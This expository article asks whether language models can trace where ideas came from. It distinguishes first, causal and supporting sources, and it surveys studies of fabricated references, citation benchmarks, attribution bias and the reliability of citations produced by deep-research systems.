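# Can language models trace where an idea came from?

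## What it means to say where an idea came from

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting what comes next in a text, after training on an enormous collection of books, papers, code and web pages. Scientists and mathematicians now use these models to search the literature, draft papers, suggest hypotheses and prove theorems. People who read the results want to know where a given claim or method came from. Tracing these origins is usually called *attribution*, but the word covers tasks that have little in common. One is checking that a footnote supports a sentence, and another is estimating which training documents shaped a model's answer. Neither task establishes who had the idea first.

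Tracing an idea to its source is harder than finding the page from which someone copied a sentence. An *idea* here means a claim, method, argument or concept that stays the same when someone rewords it.

### Why words are easier to trace than ideas

Software that looks for copied text relies on the fact that long runs of words seldom repeat by chance. *Academic Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp, 2019) describes the method. The program splits a document into overlapping sequences of a few consecutive words, called n-grams, and keeps the set as a fingerprint. It compares that fingerprint with those of other documents and extends each shared sequence, called a seed, as far as the match goes. It then discards matches too short to suggest copying.

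The sentence "The square of the hypotenuse equals the sum of the squares of the other two sides" contains fourteen three-word sequences. None of them appears in "In a right triangle, add the areas built on the two short sides and you get the area built on the long one," which states the same theorem. The equation a² + b² = c² also states the theorem, but has no words to match.

Foltýnek and colleagues rank kinds of reuse by how much of the original survives. Copying and pasting keeps the characters, swapping in synonyms keeps the sentence structure, and paraphrase and translation keep only the meaning. The least survives when the borrower takes a concept or the plan of an argument and describes it entirely in new words, which they call difficult to identify "and even harder to prove". Programs that try to detect this last kind look for similarities outside the prose, such as citations, images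 and formulas that two papers share.

Experts miss such matches too. In 1994 the nutrition researcher Mary Tai published a method in a diabetes journal for finding the area under a patient's glucose curve by cutting it into simple shapes and adding up their areas. Tai apparently did not know that this was the trapezoidal rule, which undergraduates learn in calculus and Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE. The reviewers and editors did not notice either. Tai's method looks like an *independent rediscovery*, an idea that someone reaches without drawing on the work of those who had it earlier.

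A deeper difficulty is that people can disagree about whether two ideas are the same. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise rule captures when two programs express the same algorithm, even though programmers can write algorithms down exactly, which should make them easier to compare than most ideas. One example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, so it goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops at 6. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, and takes four subtractions to bring both numbers to 6. The second could be seen as a different algorithm, or as the first with the division spelled out. On a very simple computer, where the natural way to divide is to subtract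 repeatedly, the difference disappears. If sameness is partly a matter of judgement for algorithms, it is almost certainly at least as much so for hypotheses in biology or arguments in philosophy.

### First, causal and supporting sources

Suppose everyone agrees that two texts contain the same idea. That still leaves open how the earlier text bears on the later one.

The *first source* of an idea is its earliest public statement, and whoever made that statement has *priority*. An earlier entry in a private notebook does not count. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman describe establishing priority as a series of steps, the first of which is disclosure, the release of a discovery to the worldwide community.

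A *causal source* is a text or person that the author or model drew on, whether or not it came first. An idea's *provenance* is the chain of causal sources through which it reached the present text. A *supporting source* is a text that backs a claim, whether or not anyone took the claim from it.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a model's answer, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused it. Its running example is a model that is asked for the diameter of the moon and answers 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy page with that figure supports the answer whichever model gave it, and whether or not the page was in the training data, because support is a relation between a claim and a page. A strict standard of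 support requires the page to contain the same words, while looser standards accept a paraphrase or a claim that follows logically from the page.

A document helped cause a model's answer if training the same model without that document would have changed the answer's content. Suppose a model says the moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometers. If the model retrained without the document answers "at least 3,000 kilometers", the document contributed to the original answer. If it answers 3,475,000 meters, the document did not, because the content is unchanged. A great many pages give the moon's diameter, and leaving out any one of them would probably change nothing, so a model's answer about a well-known fact may have no single causal source.

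These sources can differ in human scholarship too. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel gives an example in *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), on the blog 4gravitons. Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind physicists' present account of the nuclear forces, is named after Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills, who published it in 1954 and received the credit. According to von Hippel, Wolfgang Pauli seems to have had the idea first and done most of the key calculations, but he did not publish because the theory did not seem able to describe the real world. Von Hippel adds that there is evidence Yang had read a letter of Pauli's on the subject.

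The documents support the first half of this better than the second. In *On Pauli's invention of non-abelian Kaluza-Klein Theory in 1953*, Straumann quotes a long technical letter that Pauli sent to the physicist Abraham Pais in July 1953. It contains the central formula that Yang and Mills later introduced. Straumann was a student of Pauli's, but the letters are in print. Pauli gave two seminars on the work in Zürich that November. He held back because the equations always produced force-carrying particles with no mass. When Yang presented his joint work with Mills at Princeton in February 1954, Pauli was in the audience and asked twice what the mass was. Yang had no answer.

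Pauli wrote to Yang about this, but the letter Straumann describes dates from shortly after the Princeton seminar. It cannot have given Yang an idea he had just presented, though it arrived months before the paper came out. Von Hippel does not identify the letter, and the evidence supports no more than "may have known."

Yang did acknowledge a different kind of debt to Pauli. In *Early History of Gauge Theories and Kaluza-Klein Theories*, O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann reprint a lecture in which Yang recalled studying field theory from Pauli's articles as a graduate student. Yang was drawn to the link between gauge invariance, a symmetry of the equations, and the conservation of electric charge. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had stressed that link in the 1920s, so Pauli was a causal source for this part of the idea, though not the first.

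Even the question of who had the idea first is not fully settled. At a conference in 1938, Oskar Klein presented equations that physicists today would recognize as having the Yang–Mills form. He does not seem to have noticed the symmetry behind them, and he immediately broke it by adding masses by hand. Klein has a claim to the idea if it consists of the equations, but a much weaker one if it is the principle that generates them. Yang himself was slow to understand a connection of the kind that word-matching software misses. After the seminar, Pauli recommended a paper by Erwin Schrödinger with similar mathematics. Yang found the paper and saw the resemblance, but understood only many years later that Schrödinger's equations and the new ones were cases of a single mathematical theory.

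### What a citation is for

Which of these sources a footnote should cite depends on what the footnote is for. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) names three functions of scholarly citation: verification, credit and provenance.

To verify a claim, readers need only a source that supports it. A recent textbook is often better for this than the original paper, even if the author hadn't opened the textbook before writing the claim. Provenance, the tracing of where information came from, requires the sources that actually led the author to the claim, including informal ones such as a lecture or a conversation over lunch.

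Credit acknowledges an intellectual contribution, and academics customarily give it mainly to the first source. Von Hippel writes that authors who fail to cite the first publication of an idea get emails asking them to, and that reviewers may insist on it. Authors who leave out the later paper they actually learned the idea from are much less likely to hear about it. If authors record that kind of influence at all, they do it in the acknowledgements, where they thank colleagues for "helpful discussions", and those colleagues don't list such thanks on their CVs.

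So scholars have never kept good records of provenance, and a model that cannot supply them fails a standard that most papers also fail. People disagree about whether scholars should start. One reader replied to von Hippel that both priority and provenance matter less than pointing readers to useful background, for which a review article is often best. Another quoted Leibniz, who wanted the true origins of inventions known partly so that others could learn how people discover things. Silvello would also assign credit differently, giving it to the creators and curators of the data that went into an answer, in proportion to what each contributed. Credit would then depend on causal sources, which are much harder to establish than a publication date. Silvello complains that research on citation by language models has dealt almost entirely with verification.

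### Weights and context

How much anyone can learn about the causal sources of a model's answer depends on whether its content came from the model's *weights* or its *context*. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The context is the text given to the model with a request, including any retrieved documents. Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, call content from the weights parametric and content from the context non-parametric.

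Context remains ordinary text, so a researcher who pastes three papers into a request can later list them, reread them and look for the claim. The same is true when a search system finds the papers and adds them to the context, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. This gives a short list of possible sources, but a paper's presence on the list doesn't prove that the answer came from it, because the model can produce the same answer from its weights without using any of the papers.

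During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and adjusts the model's weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. The next stretch of text changes many of the same weights again. By the end, the weights hold the combined effect of all those changes, with no labels to show which document produced which part. Similarly, someone who has only the total of a long column of figures can't work out the separate entries from it.

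Huang and Chang contrast language models with search engines, which keep an index of the pages they have stored. A language model has no such index, and a single output usually reflects a great many training texts. Mossel (2026), who argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that models break the chain of credit in science, also says that present models keep no mapping from generated text back to the documents behind it and in general cannot recover one. Huang and Chang suggest that training models on text tagged with its sources might fix this, so the gap may be partly due to how developers train models today.

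A model can still name the people who originated an idea. Training texts often mention Yang and Mills alongside their equations, so the model learns to associate the two. But this is a fact about the history of physics, learned like any other, and it does not show which lecture notes or textbooks the model learned the equations from. Even a public, searchable copy of the training data would not settle every case, because, as Mossel observes, a known result may appear in the data in a different formulation or another language, where a search would miss it.

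### What a request for "the source" can mean

Someone who asks a model for the source of an idea could be asking any of these questions:

- Does the cited work exist? A model that cites a joint paper by Yang and Mills from 1951 has made it up, since the two began working together in 1953.
- Does the work support the claim? The 1954 paper is real, but it does not support a statement that Yang and Mills knew the mass of their particles.
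- Did the work influence the output? A model may cite the 1954 paper for equations that it learned from somebody's lecture notes.
- Was the idea already known? Tai's method was, by more than two thousand years.
- Who had it first? For the Yang–Mills equations the answer may be Klein or may be Yang and Mills, depending on what one takes the idea to be.

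## Naming a source from memory: invented references and wrong originators

A model working without search writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting one piece after another. If someone asks for a paper on hiding watermarks in source code, the model may begin with a surname that is common or often appears near the topic, then add a fitting title, a journal that might publish it, and a recent year. Each piece is likely to follow the ones before it, but the process doesn't include checking the finished reference against a catalogue.

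A model that names a source from memory can produce a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a work that does not exist. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Xu and colleagues searched the main databases and found no such article. They take the generic names and plausible journal title as clear signs that a model made up the reference.

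The same process often gets famous papers right. The title, authors and venue of a famous paper appear together in thousands of reference lists, so once a model has produced the first surname, the correct continuation is much more likely than any other. A model learns the details of a paper that ten people have cited less well, and it fills the gaps with words that are common in the field. When Xu and colleagues repeated their requests, real references recurred across runs more often than invented ones did. The titles that recurred most belonged to very well-known papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a neural network for outlining structures in medical images.

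Accuracy seems to rise fairly smoothly with a paper's fame. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Niimi in which accuracy grew with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Models do worst on recent work. Among the references Xu and colleagues collected from models, 28% of those dated 2000 were invalid, compared with almost 99% of those dated 2025. New papers have had little time to gather citations, and many appeared after the models' training data ended.

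Bad references can be wholly or partly invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reproduces two from a 2025 paper on computing education. One names Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of Denny's co-authors, as the author of "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", which does not exist. The other gives the title of a real paper, "Conversing with Copilot", but has the wrong year and lists three people who did not write it. One of their names seems to be a garbled version of a known researcher's. A reader can still find the paper by its title.

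### How often models get references wrong

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models, each from a different company, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. A program searched for every title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if it found no real title at least 90% similar, letter by letter. Half of the roughly 332,000 references the program could read were invalid. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best, with 14% invalid, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B did worst, with 95%. Claude Sonnet 4 had 22%, GPT-5 had 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 59%. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the program on 392.

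The task itself probably raises these rates, because a model that has to fill thirty places cannot stop when it runs out of papers it knows. Xu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates for everyday use. The title test also counts a badly garbled title as an invention, which may partly explain why Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, got such a different result with ChatGPT 5. They tried to make it invent a whole reference and never succeeded, although its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers.

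Models still make these errors when they have a search tool. In the test of 13 models, turning on web search together with step-by-step reasoning did not consistently lower the rates. Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5 and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search, on what should have been an easier task. They gave the models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each paper's full bibliographic entry. Every field was correct in 51% of the entries. Most of the errors were omissions, and 84% of individual fields were correct. About 2% of fields contained details with no source, and 1% contained details from a different paper.

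The three models were still more accurate on famous papers, getting 93% of fields right for highly cited papers, 82% for little-cited ones and 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search, and the gap between famous and obscure older papers fits that well. Search engines had not yet indexed the new papers properly, which probably explains the poor results for them. GPT-5, whose training data ended before 2025, got 60% of fields right for AI papers from 2025 but only 35% for those from 2026. Stronger models released since then may do better.

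How a system uses search seems to matter more than whether it has search. When Rao and Callison-Burch added a second step in which the model corrected its entry against an authoritative record, the share of fully correct entries rose from 51% to 78%. A stricter design only lets the model select a paper from a list of search results, which prevents it from citing a paper that does not exist, though it can still choose the wrong one.

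Models do poorly when asked to check references by themselves. Xu and colleagues showed each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid. Even with search turned on, the models judged only 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The references came from an audit of published papers, so many were probably hard cases.

### Telling an invention from a typing error

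Authors misspelled titles and left out co-authors long before language models existed, and databases have gaps. Counting every reference in the published literature that doesn't match a database record as invented would therefore give far too high a total.

For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, for fabricated references. A program picked out references that mentioned those conferences or arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before review, and flagged titles with no close match in four databases. The researchers then checked the 2,950 suspect papers by hand. They called a reference a fabrication only if they could find no corresponding paper, or if they found a similar one but at least two main details, such as the authors and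 the page numbers, matched no reliable source.

Only 295 papers, a tenth of those suspected, contained a fabricated reference. Twenty were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025 accounted for 154 of them, which was 3.7% of all its papers. The true number is probably higher, because the program skipped most references to other journals and conferences. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties for authors, because a false reference may have come from a search engine or reference manager that already contained it.

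Xu and colleagues similarly audited 56,381 papers on machine learning and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Their program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and 16 assistants spent about a month checking them. More than half of the flagged references were real, and another fifth pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739, the researchers classed 136 as errors, where they could still identify the intended paper, and 603 as untraceable.

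Not every untraceable reference comes from a language model. A security paper from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, cites a work that is missing from the proceedings where it supposedly appeared. People also copy one another's mistakes. For example, 16 papers cite AugMix, a well-known method for making image classifiers more robust, under the same wrong title. On average, 0.9% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, and the share rose to 1.6% in 2025.

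Bienz and colleagues checked the references in every paper from four supercomputing conferences in 2021 and 2025, ignoring small misspellings. They found no invented or reworded titles in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers. In 46 references from the 2025 papers, including those to wholly invented works, more than half of the listed authors were wrong. None of the papers disclosed using AI to generate citations, though all four conferences required authors to say how they had used it.

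Database errors also make some correct references look wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references to real computing papers whose authors did not seem to match the record. In 229 cases, the published PDF was correct and the error was in the digital library's data. They therefore count a reference as a model's invention only when repeated searches fail to find the work and the reference also contains something demonstrably false, such as an impossible page range. They found 3 such references at the main computing-education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

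Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues used a program to check references in biomedical papers for an audit that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they began with 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026. When a reference had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, the program compared the reference with the record for that identifier. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the cited work. The team counted the reference as an error if the work appeared under a different identifier, and as a fabrication if it appeared in none of the databases.

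The program flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most of these papers had only one or two, but an article on urinary surgery had 18 invented references out of 30, each under the names of real urologists. Topaz and colleagues put the program's precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the flagged references is probably a false alarm.

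The audit probably missed many more fabricated references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could include an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The researchers did not estimate how many fabrications they had missed, as Practical Neurology points out.

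Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate how common invented references are without judging each reference individually. They gathered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They tracked the share of references whose titles matched no database record. That share was fairly steady until late 2022, and they took the steady level as the ordinary rate of typing errors and database gaps. They attribute the excess since then to language models.

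By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In bioRxiv papers that were later published in journals, 85% of the invented references remained after peer review.

This method would also count any other new source of unmatched titles. But the excess is larger in fields and papers whose prose shows more signs of AI writing, which supports the researchers' interpretation. For PubMed Central, they estimate 8,140 invented references in August 2025, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of papers. Much of the difference probably comes from references without identifiers. The larger estimate may still be too low, because Zhao and colleagues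 accept a reference as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, and that can include an invented reference that other authors have copied.

### Recovering the source that an author cited

A reference can be real and correct in every detail but still point to the wrong paper. *CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 130 passages from machine-learning papers, each with one citation removed, and asks the model to name the missing paper. For example, a passage might mention a database of 10,297 conference submissions, and the answer would be the paper that introduced it.

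The models of 2024 named the right paper from memory between 4% and 18.5% of the time. Their scores were low partly because Press and colleagues had removed the passages whose source GPT-4o could already name. Human experts, who could search but had at most two minutes per passage, found the right paper for 69.7% of the passages. A system that let GPT-4o search for papers and read them found it for 35.3%.

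Later systems have closed that gap. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reached 68.1% on the same passages, using the model DeepSeek-R1 and a tool that searches the full text of papers as well as their titles and abstracts. The group then built a larger collection in *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), where Google's Gemma 4 31B reached 72.0% and GPT-5.4-mini reached 63.7% on 299 passages from papers published in 2025.

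The newer passages are easier in one respect, because the researchers kept only those whose answer turned up in a search on the passage's own words. Searching for the first eight significant words and taking the top result gave the right paper 35% of the time. All of these later systems could search, so their scores are weak evidence of what models remember.

All these tests reward a model for citing the same source as the passage's author. In their 2026 paper, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they use the author's citation as a proxy for the right source. The author may have cited a textbook, a survey or a colleague. In the earlier study, they also asked experts to judge the other papers that their system suggested, and accepted any that gave equal or stronger evidence for the claim. With the model Kimi-K2, 60% of first suggestions matched the author's citation, while 72% met the experts'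 looser standard. Several papers can meet that standard for the same claim, regardless of which came first.

In one CiteME error, the system mistook a later user of an idea for its source. The passage describes pioneering work by Reed and colleagues, who trained a conditional GAN, a kind of image-generating network, to generate images from written descriptions. The missing citation was for the conditional GAN, which Reed and colleagues did not invent, but the system searched for their paper. Half of the 50 errors that Press and colleagues analysed were, like this one, misreadings of the passage.

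A search found no benchmark that tests whether models can name the first source of an idea. Building one would be difficult, because the answer key would need cases in which historians agree on who had the idea first, and even the Yang–Mills equations might not qualify. The closest project may be *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which collects researchers' accounts of which earlier papers inspired their work. It is meant to test whether a model can find those papers from the early research question alone. That would measure how well models find an idea's causal sources, which may have appeared long after its first source.

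### Whose names come up

Quotations should be easier to attribute than ideas, because the words are fixed and people have usually recorded who wrote them. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models thousands of quotations and asked who wrote them. Without search results, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were right only about a quarter of the time, and several were right less than 10% of the time. The researchers had switched off or minimised extended reasoning, so the models might do somewhat better in normal use.

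Accuracy rose with the author's fame, which Berman and colleagues measured by the number of Google results for the name. To test whether race and gender also mattered, they matched a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man with similar numbers of results in each group of four authors. All 11 models did best on white men, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named them correctly about ten percentage points more often than authors in any other group. Some of the gap may come from differences that Google results miss, since they are a crude measure of fame.

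Models also leave out authors' names. When Berman and colleagues asked for the context of a quotation rather than its author, GPT-5.1 mentioned no author for 47% of the quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. When they repeated the request with the quotation and its author included in the model's input, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right person only about 4% of the time, and the differences between the four demographic groups nearly vanished. This suggests that many of the earlier omissions occurred because the model couldn't identify the author, though a list of quotations with names attached may also have led it to include names.

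The same bias towards famous people appears in published reference lists. Some invented references name real researchers, and Zhao and colleagues compared these researchers with those named in real references from the same month and field. The researchers in the invented references had published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations, and they were somewhat more likely to have men's names.

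Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in the same papers also favoured more productive and more highly cited authors, compared with reference lists of equal length from other papers in the same subfield and month. They suspect that models had recommended many of these real references too. If so, these recommendations affect credit far more than the invented references do, because real references greatly outnumber invented ones and no database check will flag them.

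The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It may also reflect inexperience, because people who cite invented works tend to be new to research, and newcomers may cite famous names whether or not they use a model. On arXiv, the last authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers than those in the comparison group. An experiment avoids this problem by changing only the names. Berman and colleagues describe a 2025 study by He that did this with gendered names and found that models choosing references from a list preferred papers with male authors.

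None of these studies measured whether models credit the person who popularised an idea over the person who had it first. Models probably do this often, because the training text mostly names the people scholars already cite for an idea. The sociologist Robert Merton described a "Matthew effect" in science, in which famous researchers receive more than their share of the credit. Even a model that perfectly remembered what scientists have written would reproduce that pattern.

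### Correct references that credit the wrong people

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed what is now called Stigler's law: "No scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer." *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) recounts that Stigler credited Merton with the idea. A model that cites Stigler for the law would be citing a real work that states it but, by Stigler's own account, crediting the wrong person.

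Suppose a model writes a review article with three references. It cites Stigler for Stigler's law, Reed and colleagues for the conditional GAN, and Mary Tai's 1994 article on glucose curves for a method that is really the trapezoidal rule. All three works exist, and the titles, authors and dates are correct, so the article would pass every audit described above. A reader who looked up the works would also find the cited idea in each one.

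Tai's article is the easiest of the three to catch because so many people already know the rule. Searching for the article's title would not help someone who doesn't know it, because the texts that contain the older method are not about glucose.

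## Citing retrieved documents: support, shared origins and first sources

A model that searches before it answers has the details of real papers in its context, so it can copy a title instead of guessing one. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had five AI tools search for articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. Every article the five tools named exists. A sixth tool listed one that does not exist, but the researchers excluded that search because it had used their own published data.

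If the references are real, a reader can check whether each one supports the sentence that cites it. It is much harder to find out whether the idea began in the cited paper, or whether several cited papers took it from the same source.

### From question to citation

The process is easiest to follow in Ai2 Scholar QA, the Allen Institute for AI's free system for answering scientific questions, because its developers published the code. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Ai2 Scholar QA*.

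A language model first rewrites the user's question twice, once as keywords for searching more than 100 million abstracts and once for searching 11.7 million full papers, which the system has cut into passages of a few hundred words. The second search matches texts partly by meaning. A program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts about the same thing, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Together the searches return at most 256 passages and 20 abstracts.

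A slower model then compares the question with each result and keeps the best 50. A language model copies the exact quotes from those results that help answer the question, and discards any paper that has none.

Next the model plans the sections of the answer, assigns quotes to them, and writes the sections in order, citing a paper for each claim as it goes. (Some other systems write the whole answer first and look for citations afterwards.) If no quote fits a section, the model writes that section from its weights. It is instructed to label such text "LLM Memory", so the reader depends on the model to apply the label correctly.

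According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), chat assistants in everyday use cited only 1.7% to 34% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform. The cited pages also tended to come from higher-ranked websites than the search results as a whole. That preference probably keeps out a lot of junk, but it may also exclude the first source of an idea if that source is an obscure page.

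The choice of papers also varies from run to run. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, asked Asta, which now includes Scholar QA, the same ten questions on two days in the autumn of 2025. For a question about altmetrics, which measure the attention that research gets outside academic journals, Asta reported the same numbers of passages, abstracts and relevant papers both times but cited 24 papers in the first report and 35 in the second.

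Some reports cited more papers than the search had marked as relevant. For a question about the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, the report cited 40 papers when the search had marked 30. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect hidden selection steps. Singh and colleagues describe a feature that probably explains part of the difference. When a quote cites another paper, the system can fetch that paper's abstract and cite it too. They added this so that answers could cite foundational sources that the search had missed. It is the only step in the process that moves back towards the first source, and it goes back only one link, to the paper that the quote cites.

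### What counts as support

The usual standard for whether a source supports a sentence is "attributable to identified sources", which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues set out in 2023. A sentence meets it if someone who has read the source could fairly put "According to this source" in front of the sentence. The source has to support everything in the sentence, but what the source says doesn't have to be true.

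ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published the same year, uses two scores based on a similar idea. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that either support their sentence alone or are needed because the sentence's other citations would not be enough without them.

Suppose a system writes four sentences about the trapezoidal rule, the old method that Mary Tai published in 1994:

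| Sentence | Cited work | Does the work support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| The trapezoidal rule estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into trapezoids. | A calculus textbook | Yes |
| Babylonian astronomers used the rule before 50 BCE. | A history article | Yes |
| | The calculus textbook | No |
| Mary Tai developed a method for finding the area under a glucose curve. | Tai's article | Yes |
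| Most hospitals now use this method. | Tai's article | No |

Three of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations help, so precision is 60%. Dropping the textbook from the second sentence would raise precision to 75% and leave recall unchanged.

Researchers now usually use a language model to judge whether each source supports each sentence. When Singh and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4o as the judge, the scores went up, although the systems stayed in the same order. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

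### How often the citations hold up

Deep-research systems run many searches and turn the results into a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested 14 models on this task. For each of the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But how often the page supported the claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

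More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, 79% of its citations supported their claims. With a limit of 150 calls, only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers think models get worse at matching each fact to the page it came from as they retrieve more pages.

Some of the failures may come from the scoring. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the model may not have meant it to cover. If models that search more also write longer passages, this could explain part of the drop.

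Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the stage at which deep-research systems lose the support for their claims. These systems usually divide the work among several agents, each a model with its own job. One agent summarizes web pages, another combines the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Citation recall for three leading open-source systems was 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%.

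In the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, snippets copied from a single page had errors 4% of the time, but the agent that combined several sources into notes made errors in 71% of its sentences. Not all of these errors reached the final report. Roughly 31% of the errors in the report were statements that went beyond the material the agent had received, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as omitting a citation that the notes had included. In the weakest system, the orchestrator repeatedly cited a source for an invented statistic.

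Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets instead of the notes. On a larger set of questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

A study's results also depend on how it counts partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations of real works that three models gave when answering unsolved biomedical questions. A judge model rated 37% of the cited works as supporting the claim, 47% as partly supporting it, and 16% as the wrong paper. The success rate is 37%, or 84% if partial support counts. Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as a failure if its support was absent or uncertain, which helps explain their low figures.

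*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) reports that in financial research, a reader cannot verify 10–20% of claims from the citations. In one example, a report states that British competition regulators closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cites gives the date as 3 November.

The Spanish plume study used newer models and an easier task. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, the full text of 102 articles and asked for a supporting quotation from each. All 201 quotations the agents offered appear word for word in the articles they named. Two experts also found the agents' syntheses largely accurate, though not very insightful.

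### When the right citation has the wrong origin

In the trapezoidal rule example, the sentence that credits Mary Tai with a method scores perfectly on both recall and precision, although the method is about two thousand years older than Tai's article.

Review articles can cause the same problem on a larger scale. A review condenses other people's results into clear sentences, so it is easy for a search to find, and it supports any claim that repeats those sentences. A system could cite one review for twenty ideas and score perfectly on precision and recall without naming any of the people who had the ideas. No one seems to have published a count of how often this happens.

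An idea can also change as people repeat it. In 1968 Carlson and Ludlam described the Spanish plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer. One of the AI syntheses that Al Kalbani and colleagues examined calls it a warm, moist layer, even though the model was given the 1968 article. Several of the 102 articles also describe it that way, so a citation to any of those would support the sentence, but a reader who followed it would not learn that the original description was different.

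In another case, the tool NotebookLM attributed a quotation to a 2024 article by Fery and Faranda. The quoted sentence appears word for word in a referee's comment on the manuscript, but not in the article.

Often the first source isn't in the context. Without access to a university library, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles on the Spanish plume, none of them from before 1995. With a library login it found 82, including three of the four from before 1995. The journal *Weather* published about a third of the articles, but its issues from before about 2005 are online only as scanned images, so even subscribers can't search them for a phrase. First sources are the oldest, so these gaps are likely to affect them most.

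### Tracing single sentences and claims

A citation usually points to a whole paper. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, tried to be more exact by linking each sentence of a summary or answer to particular sentences in a set of documents. Each link has one of four labels: "quotation" for copied words, "compression" for a paraphrase or summary, "inference" for something that follows from the source, and a fourth for the remaining cases, such as contradictions.

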